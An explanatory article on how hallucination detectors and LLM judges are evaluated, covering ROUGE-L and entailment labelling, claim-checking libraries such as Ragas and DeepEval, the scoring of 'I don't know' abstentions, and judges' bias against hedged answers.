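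The authors also tested an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It labelled an answer as hallucinated if it estimated less than a 50% probability that the answer followed from the reference. This rule marked 468 of the 499 sound answers as hallucinated, and over 98% of the model's errors on each of the three generators' answers were false positives. Agreement with the annotator was close to chance (κ between 0.025 and 0.053). Even with the best threshold for each generator, κ stayed below 0.4.

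These results come from English questions with short references, and from three small models that hallucinated often. One annotator's labels serve as the truth, even where the second annotator disagreed, and nobody logged how often the annotators looked things up. A length limit also cut off 258 of the 900 answers. GPT-5-mini with the factuality prompt reached κ = 0.80 on complete answers but 0.53 on truncated ones. Agreement also declined with length among complete answers, so long answers from a current chatbot may be harder to label than the ones tested here.

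### Labels from word overlap

Many detector papers label answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that researchers developed for grading summaries. The common variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the answer n and the reference m, then:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (n + m)

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how this goes wrong. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15. This is below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the label is "hallucinated". At that threshold, no answer of six or more words can pass when the reference is a single word. Asked how many episodes a season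 of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model answered "23 episodes", but the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

The authors collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to about 11,600 questions, and labelled them with both ROUGE-L and a judge, GPT-4o-mini. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, when the prompt contained no example answers. The choice of labels also changed which detectors looked best. These are AUROC scores on the same Mistral answers:

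| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length alone beat all eight other methods under ROUGE labels, because ROUGE penalises length. Semantic entropy rose from sixth under ROUGE labels to first under the judge's. Perplexity's score dropped by 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides the drop by the lower score. Overlap labels don't always inflate results. On Llama's answers, perplexity averaged 0.715 under overlap labels and 0.725 under the judge's.

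Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. Measured against their labels, ROUGE had a precision of 40.1% and the judge 73.6%, and both had a recall of 95.7%. The 200 answers were chosen because ROUGE and the judge tended to disagree on them, so 40.1% understates ROUGE's precision on a typical sample.

Changing the ROUGE threshold shifts the errors but doesn't remove them. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the threshold to their human labels and got values between 0.03 and 0.07, because long answers score so low. At that level, a wrong answer can be labelled correct if it shares a single word with the reference. On Mistral's answers, the tuned labels had 12 false positives and 81 false negatives. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) also found that how well overlap labels agreed with people depended heavily on the threshold, and that answer length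 had little effect on judge labels.

Good agreement with human labels can be misleading when most answers in a test set are hallucinated. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic metrics with human labels on five collections of answers. A GPT-4o-mini judge did best on average, but on one collection of dialogues a trained consistency metric scored higher, with an F1 of 0.74 against the judge's 0.71 (averaged over both classes, weighted by class size). The metric had labelled 3,804 of the 3,805 replies as hallucinated. About four fifths of them were, so it could score well by giving nearly every reply the same label.

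### What the labels do with "I don't know"

Both formulas label a bare "I don't know" as sound, since claims(a) is empty. But ROUGE, which measures word overlap, scores an abstention zero if it shares no word with the reference, so it labels that abstention a hallucination at every threshold above zero.

Few models reply with only "I don't know", however. The table shows how each rule would label some longer replies to the earlier question of when *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018.

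| Reply | Groundedness | Factuality | ROUGE-L at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Sound | Sound | Hallucinated |
| "I don't know the date, but the album came out in September 2018." | Hallucinated | Sound | Hallucinated |
| "I don't know the date, but the album came out in 2016." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "The album was never certified Gold." | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

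The second reply is honest and more useful than the first, yet it counts as sound only under the factuality criterion. An explanation such as "my training data end in 2023" can cause the same problem, since no reference answer supports a claim about the model. In the elaboration test, for example, one answer began with a line about coming from "a helpful and honest AI" and then correctly denied that any animal can speak as well as a person. GPT-5-mini labelled the full answer as hallucinated and the bare denial as sound.

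According to the appendix to the Helsinki study, annotators did not count a vague, incomplete or non-committal answer as a hallucination unless it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false claim. In one worked example, the reply "I am not sure" to a question about the capital of France is labelled 0 (not a hallucination) because it is unhelpful but asserts nothing false. The factuality prompt for the judges has the same rule, but in its decision tree the judge checks whether the core answer conflicts with the reference before checking whether the reply is a refusal, so a hedged wrong date counts as a hallucination. A longer version of the prompt also covers questions whose reference is itself a non-answer, such as "I have no comment". For these questions, a confident, specific claim counts as a hallucination, and a refusal does not.

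The short groundedness prompt has no rule for refusals, so it left the label to each judge. The decision-tree version has a rule to pass refusals that make no factual claim, but its false positives rose from 266 to 317. Mislabelled refusals are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors under the groundedness criterion. All seven judges labelled a refusal correctly in the check on simple cases. But the study doesn't report how many of its 900 answers were abstentions or how often the judges mislabelled them, so a high κ on those answers is weak evidence that the judges label "I don't know" correctly.

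Janiak and colleagues use a judge that sorts answers into correct, incorrect and refused, then count every refusal as a hallucination. When the prompt included five example answers, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, up from 139 without examples. It refused 924 of the 4,150 questions from another set, SQuAD. On both sets, refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. A detector that caught every false answer and passed every refusal would therefore have had a recall of about 73%. The comparison with human labels couldn't show that refusals were being counted as hallucinations, because the researchers also converted the annotators' "refuse" verdicts to "incorrect".

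Kulkarni and colleagues also found that the score for an abstention depends on the metric. Some versions of Google's Gemma model scored poorly on similarity to the reference but better with the GPT-4o-mini judge. When the researchers read the answers, they found that these models often abstained, which the similarity metric penalized and the judge did not. However, the judge prompt counted an answer as hallucinated if it was fully consistent with the reference answers but said more than they did, so an abstention with a true remark attached could still be labelled a hallucination. The human labels for the dialogues offer little help here, because the researchers dropped every reply that annotators had marked as "generic".

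Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state which criterion they mean and check their labelling program against a small set of human labels. This check works for abstentions only if the set contains enough of them and the human labellers apply the intended rule. A keyword search can find candidates, but someone has to read the matches. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, a search for refusals also matched an answer about the song "Can't Hold Me Down".

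In *MAM-AI*, the study of a medical app in Zanzibar, such a check ruled out using the model gpt-oss-120b to label hallucinations. The author had already used the model to grade the quality of answers, but it failed validation criteria set in advance because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. The author used Lynx and GPT-5 instead, and left refusals out of the hallucination rate.

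## Detectors that compare an answer with a source text

Some detectors apply the groundedness criterion directly, by comparing the answer with a source text. An entailment model compares the whole answer with the source in one step. A claim checker splits the answer into claims, checks each one, and reports the share that the source supports.

Abstentions cause trouble for both designs. Take the question of when the RIAA certified *Cry Pretty* as Gold, and suppose there are two articles about the album. The short article mentions only its release in September 2018. The full article also gives the certification date, October 23, 2018. A good detector would treat three possible answers as follows:

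| Answer | With the short article | With the full article |
|---|---|---|
| "March 3, 2019." | Fabricated: flag it | Fabricated: flag it |
| "I don't know." | Justified abstention: pass it | Needless refusal: pass it |
| "The document does not give the date." | True of the article: pass it | False of the article: flag it |

### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. The usual output is three probabilities that add up to 1:

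- entailment: the premise implies the hypothesis
- contradiction: the premise implies that the hypothesis is false
- neutral: the premise settles the matter neither way

In hallucination detection, the source is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis. A bare date is not a statement, so the software first has to combine it with the question: "The RIAA certified *Cry Pretty* as Gold on March 3, 2019." An ideal model would then classify the three answers like this:

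| Answer | With the short article | With the full article |
|---|---|---|
| "March 3, 2019." | Neutral | Contradiction |
| "I don't know." | Neutral | Neutral |
| "The document does not give the date." | Neutral or entailment | Contradiction |

The operator still needs a rule for turning these classes into flags. A strict rule flags every answer that the source does not entail, while a lenient rule flags only answers that the source contradicts. With the full article, the lenient rule classifies all three answers correctly, but the strict rule wrongly flags "I don't know". With the short article, neither rule works, because the strict rule flags both the fabricated date and "I don't know", and the lenient rule flags neither.

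Moving the threshold doesn't really solve this problem. The short article neither supports nor contradicts either answer, so entailment can't distinguish the fabrication from the abstention. A real entailment model will score the two somewhat differently, but only because they are worded differently. The problem arises when the source doesn't contain the answer, which is exactly when the answering model ought to abstain.

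The Helsinki study's entailment labels, which marked nearly all sound answers as hallucinated, came from a strict rule of this kind.

### Claim checkers

A claim checker works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short, self-contained claims.
2. A judge or an entailment model compares each claim with the source.
3. The software divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.
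4. It flags the answer if this share falls below a threshold.

*Faithfulness*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source library Ragas, illustrates the calculation with an answer about Albert Einstein. The source describes him as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879. The answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The source supports the country but not the date, so one of the answer's two claims is supported and the score is 0.5.

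*RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese guide to the library's prompts, reproduces those used in both language-model steps. The first includes the question as well as the answer, so that the model can fill in what a short answer leaves out. In one trial, the question was whether water freezes at 100 degrees and the answer was "no". The model turned this into the claim that water does not freeze at 100 degrees.

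Under the second prompt, a claim gets a verdict of 1 if it "can be directly inferred" from the source and 0 otherwise. In one of the prompt's built-in examples, the claim that a student called John has a part-time job gets a 0 because the text has no information about a job. This is the same strict entailment rule as before, applied to one claim at a time. Ragas can also use a small classifier from the company Vectara for this step.

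Splitting the answer into claims shows which part is wrong, but averaging their scores can hide the error again. DeepEval, another popular library, has a default pass mark of 0.5, according to the *Faithfulness* page of its documentation. The answer with Einstein's wrong birthday would just pass, and an answer with one invented date and nine supported claims would pass with 0.9. DeepEval also has a strict mode that accepts only a perfect score.

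Flagging any answer with at least one unsupported claim avoids this dilution, but makes false positives more likely on long answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims and its errors are independent, this rule will flag a fully supported answer with 20 claims about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). The rule has a clear advantage for abstentions because it passes any answer without claims, whereas the supported share is undefined for such answers.

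### Zero supported claims out of zero

If the first step finds no claims in "I don't know", the supported share is 0/0, and the programmer has to decide what the software returns. The options match the three ways testers treat abstentions. A missing value leaves them out, a score of 1 counts them as sound, and a score of 0 counts them as errors.

How the software scores abstentions can greatly change the average. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a mean faithfulness score of 0.9 and abstains on 40 other questions. The reported average is 0.90 if the software skips the abstentions, 0.94 if it scores them as 1, and 0.54 if it scores them as 0.

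At least in version 0.1.3, Ragas could return a missing value instead of a faithfulness score when the answer was a refusal. In *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, aldrinjenson (2024) reported on the library's GitHub page that questions outside the source sometimes produced the score NaN ("not a number"). A developer replied that this was deliberate. If the question is where Einstein was born and the answer is "sorry not possible", he explained, "it's not that the answer is unfaithful", so the answer should not get a score. The claim-splitting prompt at the time included a refusal as an example, with an empty list of claims as the correct output.

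A missing score is a sensible way to represent "not applicable", but it can also mean that the judge model failed. Other users in the same discussion got NaN for answers that clearly contained claims. One of them logged the output of the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It had extracted the claim correctly but then kept generating new questions and answers until it reached its length limit, and Ragas could not parse the result. Counting every NaN as an honest "I don't know" would therefore include some judge failures.

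In most programming languages, both "NaN is below 0.5" and "NaN is at least 0.5" are false. Two programs that treat every ordinary score identically can therefore treat an abstention scored as NaN differently. A program that flags scores below 0.5 will pass it, while one that passes scores of at least 0.5 and flags everything else will flag it.

The software reaches 0/0 only if the claim-splitting step finds no claims in the answer. The version 0.3 prompt in the Japanese guide has a single example, about Einstein's life, which doesn't include a refusal. A judge that expands "no" into a full sentence might also expand "I don't know" into "The certification date is unknown". The source does not support that claim, so the score would be 0/1 and the detector would flag the answer.

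Reimplementations add more variation. *RAGas 忠实度 Faithfulness* (Xia, 2025) presents a version that also returns NaN when there are no claims, but its claim-splitting prompt receives the answer without the question. This version therefore cannot turn a bare "March 3, 2019" into a checkable statement about the album, and a fabricated date might get no score either.

### When the source is silent about a claim

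DeepEval divides "truthful" claims by all claims, and its documentation counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the source. This is the lenient entailment rule. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation for a version of DeepEval in the programming language Elixir, spells out three verdicts for each claim:

- "yes": the source supports the claim
- "no": the source contradicts it
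- "idk": the source does not mention it

The "idk" verdict is the judge's assessment of one claim in the answer. It doesn't indicate whether the model under test said "I don't know". A confident fabrication can get an "idk" for every claim, while an answer that only says "I don't know" may get no verdict because it contains no claims to assess.

By default, an "idk" verdict counts in the answer's favour. In one DeepEvalEx example, the source states that a piece of software supports JSON, and the answer adds that it also supports XML. The verdict is "idk", so the XML claim doesn't lower the score, even though it might be made up.

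eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, describes an extreme case. A system gave a detailed answer to a question about 5G networks, but its search had retrieved only tables of contents from the technical standards. The judge returned "idk" for all 20 claims, and the score was 1.00. The accompanying explanation was that the answer "fully aligns" with the source.

The option `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, which is off by default, changes the calculation:

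- default: score = (all claims − "no" verdicts) / all claims
- with the penalty: score = (all claims − "no" verdicts − "idk" verdicts) / all claims

With the penalty, the 5G answer would score 0. But eyanpen found that the judge also returned "idk" for a fair summary of detailed passages, because no single passage stated it directly. The penalty would lower the score for that summary too.

The DeepEval documentation is inconsistent on this point. Under its definition, a claim is faithful if the source does not contradict it, but under an FAQ answer on the same page, even a true claim is unfaithful if it is missing from the retrieved text. The 5G case follows the definition.

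The table applies the documented rules of both libraries to the short article. A real judge could extract other claims or reach other verdicts.

| Answer, and how the checker reads it | Ragas | DeepEval, default | DeepEval, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "March 3, 2019", one claim that the article does not mention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know", no claims | NaN (version 0.1.3) | Not documented | Not documented |
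| "I don't know", expanded into a claim that the article does not mention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The document does not give the date", judged as not mentioned | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The document does not give the date", judged as supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the checker has turned an abstention into a claim, the penalty applies to it just as it would to a fabrication. Developers who turn the option on to catch invented dates may therefore also flag honest "I don't know" answers.

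DeepEval now has another mode that could separate the two. A judging model called Jev receives the whole answer and the source, and assesses whether the source supports every factual claim, whether the answer is free of contradictions with it, and how much of the answer is grounded. The final score is the average of these results, weighted 2, 1 and 1. For the fabricated date and the short article, ideal results would be 0, 1 and 0, which gives a score of 0.25.

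For "I don't know", the first two statements are logically true because the answer makes no claims that could violate them. The score is then at least 0.75 whatever the third result is, and the answer passes. If Jev instead treats "every claim is supported" as false for an answer with no claims, the score is at most 0.5. Whether this mode solves the problem or reproduces it therefore depends on how Jev handles answers with no claims, which a tester can check by running a few dozen abstentions through it.

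### Why faithfulness rose when the sources were removed

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five ways of searching for passages to answer 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and the same model judged them using DeepEval. As a baseline, the authors also ran the questions without any retrieved passages. These were the mean scores:

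| Measure | With passages (range over five methods) | Without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.893–0.902 | 0.978 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.658–0.701 | 0.287 |

The condition with no source text therefore received the highest faithfulness score in the study. Bal and Puhan call this a measurement artefact. DeepEval lowers the score only for contradictions, and an answer cannot contradict an empty source. The score should therefore have been exactly 1, so the judge presumably wrongly reported a few contradictions.

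The artefact also obscures how the model behaved. The model was told to use only the supplied documents and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if those were insufficient. It had no documents, so it should have abstained on all 250 questions. The low relevancy score would fit a model that usually abstained, but the paper describes the answers as generic biomedical text that missed the question, and it does not count the abstentions. A faithfulness score near 1 is compatible with 250 honest abstentions, 250 answers made up from memory, or any mixture of the two.

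Ragas's formula would have scored the same answers very differently. Claims unsupported by a source would have scored 0, and abstentions that made no claims would have had no score. Two tools that both report "faithfulness" could therefore score the same batch of answers at opposite ends of the scale.

The default rule also weakens Bal and Puhan's conclusion that their prompt suppresses hallucination, which they base on the uniformly high scores with passages. A claim that the model added from memory would have lowered the score only if a passage contradicted it. The scores are therefore better evidence that the answers rarely conflicted with the passages than that the passages supported the answers.

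One recommendation is to read faithfulness together with answer relevancy. The documentation for ax-foundry, an evaluation tool, advises against using faithfulness when there is no retrieved text.

### "The document does not give the date"

This answer makes a checkable claim about the document, not about the album. A checker can confirm a positive claim by finding one supporting sentence, but it has to examine the entire source to confirm that something is missing.

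The John example in the Ragas prompt shows how easily a judge could get this wrong. The claim that John has a part-time job gets a 0 because the text contains no information about one. If a model had instead answered "The text does not say whether John has a part-time job," the answer would be correct and almost identical to the reason given for the 0. But none of the examples in the prompt shows a claim of this kind getting a 1, and a judge that gives a 0 whenever the text lacks information would flag it.

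DeepEval extracts a list of facts from the source before it checks the claims, and users can limit the list to the facts that the judge rates most important. The list won't normally include what the source leaves out, so a true statement that something is absent will probably get the verdict "idk". Limiting the list can also cause DeepEval to miss a false statement of absence. If the full article gives the certification date but the list omits it, nothing on the list contradicts the claim that the article has no date.

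Some checkers divide a long source into passages, compare the claim with each one, and keep the best result. This works for positive claims, since one supporting passage is enough. But suppose an answer says the source gives no date, when one of its ten passages does. The other nine passages fit the claim, so keeping the best result would pass a false statement. For claims of absence, the checker should keep the worst result instead.

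A tester also has to decide whether "the document" means the retrieved text or the original article. If a search misses the passage with the date, an answer saying that the document gives no date is true of the retrieved text but false of the article. According to DeepEval's documentation, the metric uses the text already retrieved and leaves the quality of the search to other measures, so by that standard the answer is grounded.

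TruLens, another open-source library, has a version of its groundedness check that considers answerability, meaning whether the source contains an answer to the question. An abstention counts as grounded if the source lacks the answer and as ungrounded if the source has it. The check correctly classifies both honest abstentions with the short article and the false statement about the full article. But it also marks the needless refusal, a plain "I don't know" with the full article, as ungrounded, which is a false positive.

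Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* recommends a simpler rule. Hedges and statements of inability, such as "I could not find this in the documentation", are not claims, and the judge must not penalise them. Under this rule the detector passes all honest abstentions, but it also passes needless refusals and false denials that the source has the answer. An operator who wants to catch those denials also needs to check whether the source answers the question.

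### How cloud services and integrations report the result

Commercial platforms often reduce groundedness to a single verdict or score. DataRobot offers a test in which a judge decides either that the source fully supports the answer or that the answer introduces unsupported claims, and this grade becomes a score of 1 or 0. "I don't know" fits neither description, because the source doesn't support it and it introduces no claims, but the judge still has to pick one.

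IBM's *Faithfulness evaluation metric* (2025) describes a metric that measures how grounded the output is in the source. With IBM's fine-tuned judging models, it also lists the source sentences that contributed most to the answer. A reviewer can use these sentences to check a date in the answer, but an abstention has no supporting sentence to list.

Wrappers around other tools can change the meaning of a score. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, can run the TruLens groundedness check. MLflow's code returns "yes" for a score of at least 0.5 and "no" for a lower one, but produces an error if the score is negative, which means the judge's reply was unreadable. Separating these failures from verdicts avoids the confusion that Ragas users had with NaN. But if a NaN ever reached this code, the result would be "no", because NaN is neither negative nor at least 0.5.

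Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes a Ragas-based faithfulness score that divides the number of contradicting statements by the total number of statements. Ragas itself divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims. For Einstein's wrong birthday, both calculations give 0.5. For the fabricated certification date checked against the short article, both give 0, because the article neither supports nor contradicts the date. But 0 is the worst possible score under the Ragas formula and the best if the score counts contradictions. Anyone comparing results across platforms should first run one known fabrication through each.

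### Relevance scores penalise abstention on purpose

Developers often report faithfulness alongside answer relevancy, which measures whether a reply addresses the question. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* explains the calculation. A language model reads only the answer and generates three questions that it might be answering. The software converts these and the original question into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings:

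relevancy = (1/3) × [cos(g₁, q) + cos(g₂, q) + cos(g₃, q)]

Here q is the embedding of the original question, and g₁ to g₃ are those of the generated ones.

An abstention that repeats the question would score well on this formula, because a model can easily reconstruct the question from an answer like "I don't know whether Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan". The Ragas code therefore contains an extra rule, which the Japanese guide reproduces but the official page leaves out. Each time the model generates a question, it also marks whether the answer is "noncommittal". The prompt gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. If the model marks the answer noncommittal all three times, the score is 0.

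The rule can be unstable because it requires all three marks. If the model recognises an abstention 90% of the time and its three attempts are independent, all three will recognise it only 73% of the time. The other 27% of abstentions would keep their full similarity score. The prompt's wording could also cause a hedged but correct answer to be marked as an abstention, since "I'm not sure, but I think it was October 23, 2018" begins with one of the listed phrases.

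A relevancy score of 0 for "I don't know" is defensible, because the user did not get an answer. It becomes a problem when someone averages relevancy with faithfulness and treats the result as a measure of hallucination. With the short article, the fabricated date gets 0 for faithfulness. If its relevancy is 0.92, the score Ragas reports for a direct answer about the first Super Bowl, its average is 0.46. The abstention has no faithfulness score and a relevancy of 0, so it averages 0 if the software skips missing values, which ranks it below the fabrication.

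Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* also treats refusals as not relevant, even when refusing was right, but has the judge record each refusal as a separate score. A team can then see whether relevance fell because the model gave worse answers or because it abstained more often. Fox (2024) wrote a separate metric called "dontknowness", which measures how clearly an answer conveys a lack of knowledge. Fox used it on questions chosen because the sources did not contain the answers, so a high score meant the model had responded correctly.

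## Language-model judges and hedged answers

An LLM judge reads the whole reply, including any doubt the model expresses. "I'm not sure, but I think it was October 23, 2018" gives the right date for *Cry Pretty*, so a judge that checks correctness should accept it. If the judge rejects it because of the hedge, a model that expresses doubt scores worse than one that leaves it out, and a detector built on that judge blocks correct answers.

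### One answer, three wordings

Comparing a judge's verdicts on hedged and plain answers can't reveal such a bias. Models tend to hedge on questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong, so a fair judge would also reject hedged answers more often. Researchers therefore use a paired design, in which the judge grades the same answer in several wordings:

- plain: "October 23, 2018."
- confident: "I am certain that it was October 23, 2018."
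- doubtful: "I'm not sure, but I think it was October 23, 2018."

The date is the same each time, so only the phrase, or chance, can change the verdict.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the first benchmark of this kind for LLM judges. Its 2,000 question-answering items use answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing that people had already graded. GPT-4o inserted expressions of confidence or doubt into these answers, drawn from the 20 most common of each in language models' output, and annotators corrected any that sounded unnatural. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct.

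The table shows how often five judges agreed with the human labels on GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong:

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, confident | Correct, doubtful | Wrong, plain | Wrong, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
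| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

When a judge is used as a hallucination detector, its recall is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of correct answers it rejects. Adding expressions of doubt to answers raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate from 7.3% to 26.3%, while its recall rose only from 82.1% to 88.6%. Youden's J (recall minus the false-positive rate) fell from 0.75 to 0.62. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they expressed doubt.

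GPT-4-turbo was an exception to the pattern, accepting slightly more of the doubtful answers, both right and wrong. More capable judges weren't always more robust. Doubt lowered GPT-4o's agreement with correct answers by 19 points, but lowered the older GPT-3.5-turbo's by only about 5. The effect also depended on which system wrote the answers. GPT-4o's agreement with New Bing's correct answers fell by just 6.6 points.

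The wording of answers barely affected human graders' accuracy. Nine people graded 100 of the items, three for each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain and confident answers and 87.0% on doubtful ones. They agreed less on doubtful answers (κ = 0.68) than on plain ones (κ = 0.79), so hedges may make an answer harder to grade without making people more likely to reject it. But each wording had different graders, which could also explain the difference in agreement.

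### The verdict switch rate

EMBER's researchers also count how many verdicts change when they add a phrase. C2I is the share of all verdicts that go from correct to incorrect, judged against the human label, and I2C is the share that go the other way:

verdict switch rate = C2I + I2C

change in accuracy = I2C − C2I

When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's correct answers, expressions of doubt in those answers changed 19.8% of its verdicts. Of all its verdicts, 19.4% went from right to wrong and 0.4% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

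Accuracy can also hide changes in a judge's verdicts. In EMBER's other 823 items, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When both responses expressed doubt, Llama-3-8B switched 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points because 12.0% of all verdicts went from incorrect to correct and 10.1% went from correct to incorrect.

A judge may also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. In tests of other biases, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure this and subtract it:

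excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on plain repetition

EMBER's switch rate has no such correction, so GPT-4-turbo's rate of 3.2% on doubtful correct answers could be mostly noise. But GPT-4o's gap, 19.4% against 0.4%, is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4-turbo also showed the bias on the instruction items. Its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.3% when the correct response was hedged and the wrong one was stated plainly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than guessing.

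A judge's bias against hedged answers can reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's responses, they won only 22.8%. Changes to the judge's prompt reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Has the bias shrunk?

EMBER's judges are now old. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested newer ones on 351 pairs of responses that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the worse response in an assertive tone and toned down the better one. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's right choices became wrong:

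| Judge | Right choices overturned |
|---|---|
| Prometheus-7B (trained specifically as a judge) | 68.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |

These figures suggest a large improvement since GPT-3.5-turbo, but much of it may have come before 2025. EMBER has a similar condition, where the correct response expresses doubt and the wrong one confidence. By the same measure, GPT-4o reversed only 3.9% of its correct choices in that condition, and GPT-4-turbo 5.0%. EMBER's items are probably easier, since GPT-3.5-turbo reversed only 20.7% on them, but the best judges of 2024 may already have been about as robust in comparisons as those of 2025. GPT-4o's large losses came when it graded single answers, which the newer test doesn't cover.

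The test may also understate the bias, because Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if another LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human ranking. This filter could remove the pairs most likely to mislead a judge.

Reward models, which score responses during training, can heavily penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and had five reward models compare them with unhedged wrong answers. With the phrase added, the models picked the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 points.

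Two of these models, from the Skywork family, also appear in the test by Zhou and colleagues. In that test, assertive wording overturned only 6.3% and 7.0% of their correct choices, while in the test by Fein and colleagues they lost 27.1 and 23.1 points when answers expressed doubt. One plausible reason for the difference is response length, since a hedge makes up much of a one-line answer but little of a long chat response. A judge that passes a bias test on long responses may therefore fail on short factual answers.

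Fein and colleagues also found a way to reduce the penalty for hedging. They averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. The penalty shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The method works only on judges whose activations are accessible.

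Some recent tests use tasks that have no reference answer. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tests three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, as reviewers of scientific papers. All three gave lower scores when hedges were added to confidently written versions of the papers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs scoring job interviews gave hedged answers an average of 2.610 and confident answers an average of 3.276. A human reviewer or employer might also prefer confident wording, so these lower scores are weaker evidence of error than the rejection of correct answers in EMBER.

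Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but did not test them on hedged answers. These judges hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, as many earlier judges did. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of text, were easier to sway. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Jev, the judging model in DeepEval's newer mode, is a typed decision model, so testers should check how it scores hedged answers.

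Current general-purpose models thus seem to show less of this bias than GPT-3.5-turbo when they compare two responses, but they still show some. None of these studies repeats EMBER's question-answering test on a 2026 judge, so it is unclear how often such a judge rejects a correct answer because it expresses doubt.

### When a judge may fairly mark down a hedge

Some hedges may deserve a penalty. If a model attached "possibly" to every claim, its readers couldn't tell which claims to trust. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalises excessive hedging. It allows more hedges in longer descriptions, and each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges cut the reward by 39%.

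This penalty counts hedges without checking whether the doubt was warranted. That depends on calibration. A phrase is calibrated if:

share of answers with the phrase that are right = probability that readers take the phrase to mean

A language-model judge's verdicts may not show whether a hedge was appropriate. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, and a model gives 100 answers with "probably", of which 70 are right. The model's use of the word is perfectly calibrated. A judge that checks only correctness accepts 70 answers and rejects 30, but it would do the same if the model had written "certainly" every time. A judge that penalizes hedges might reject all 100.

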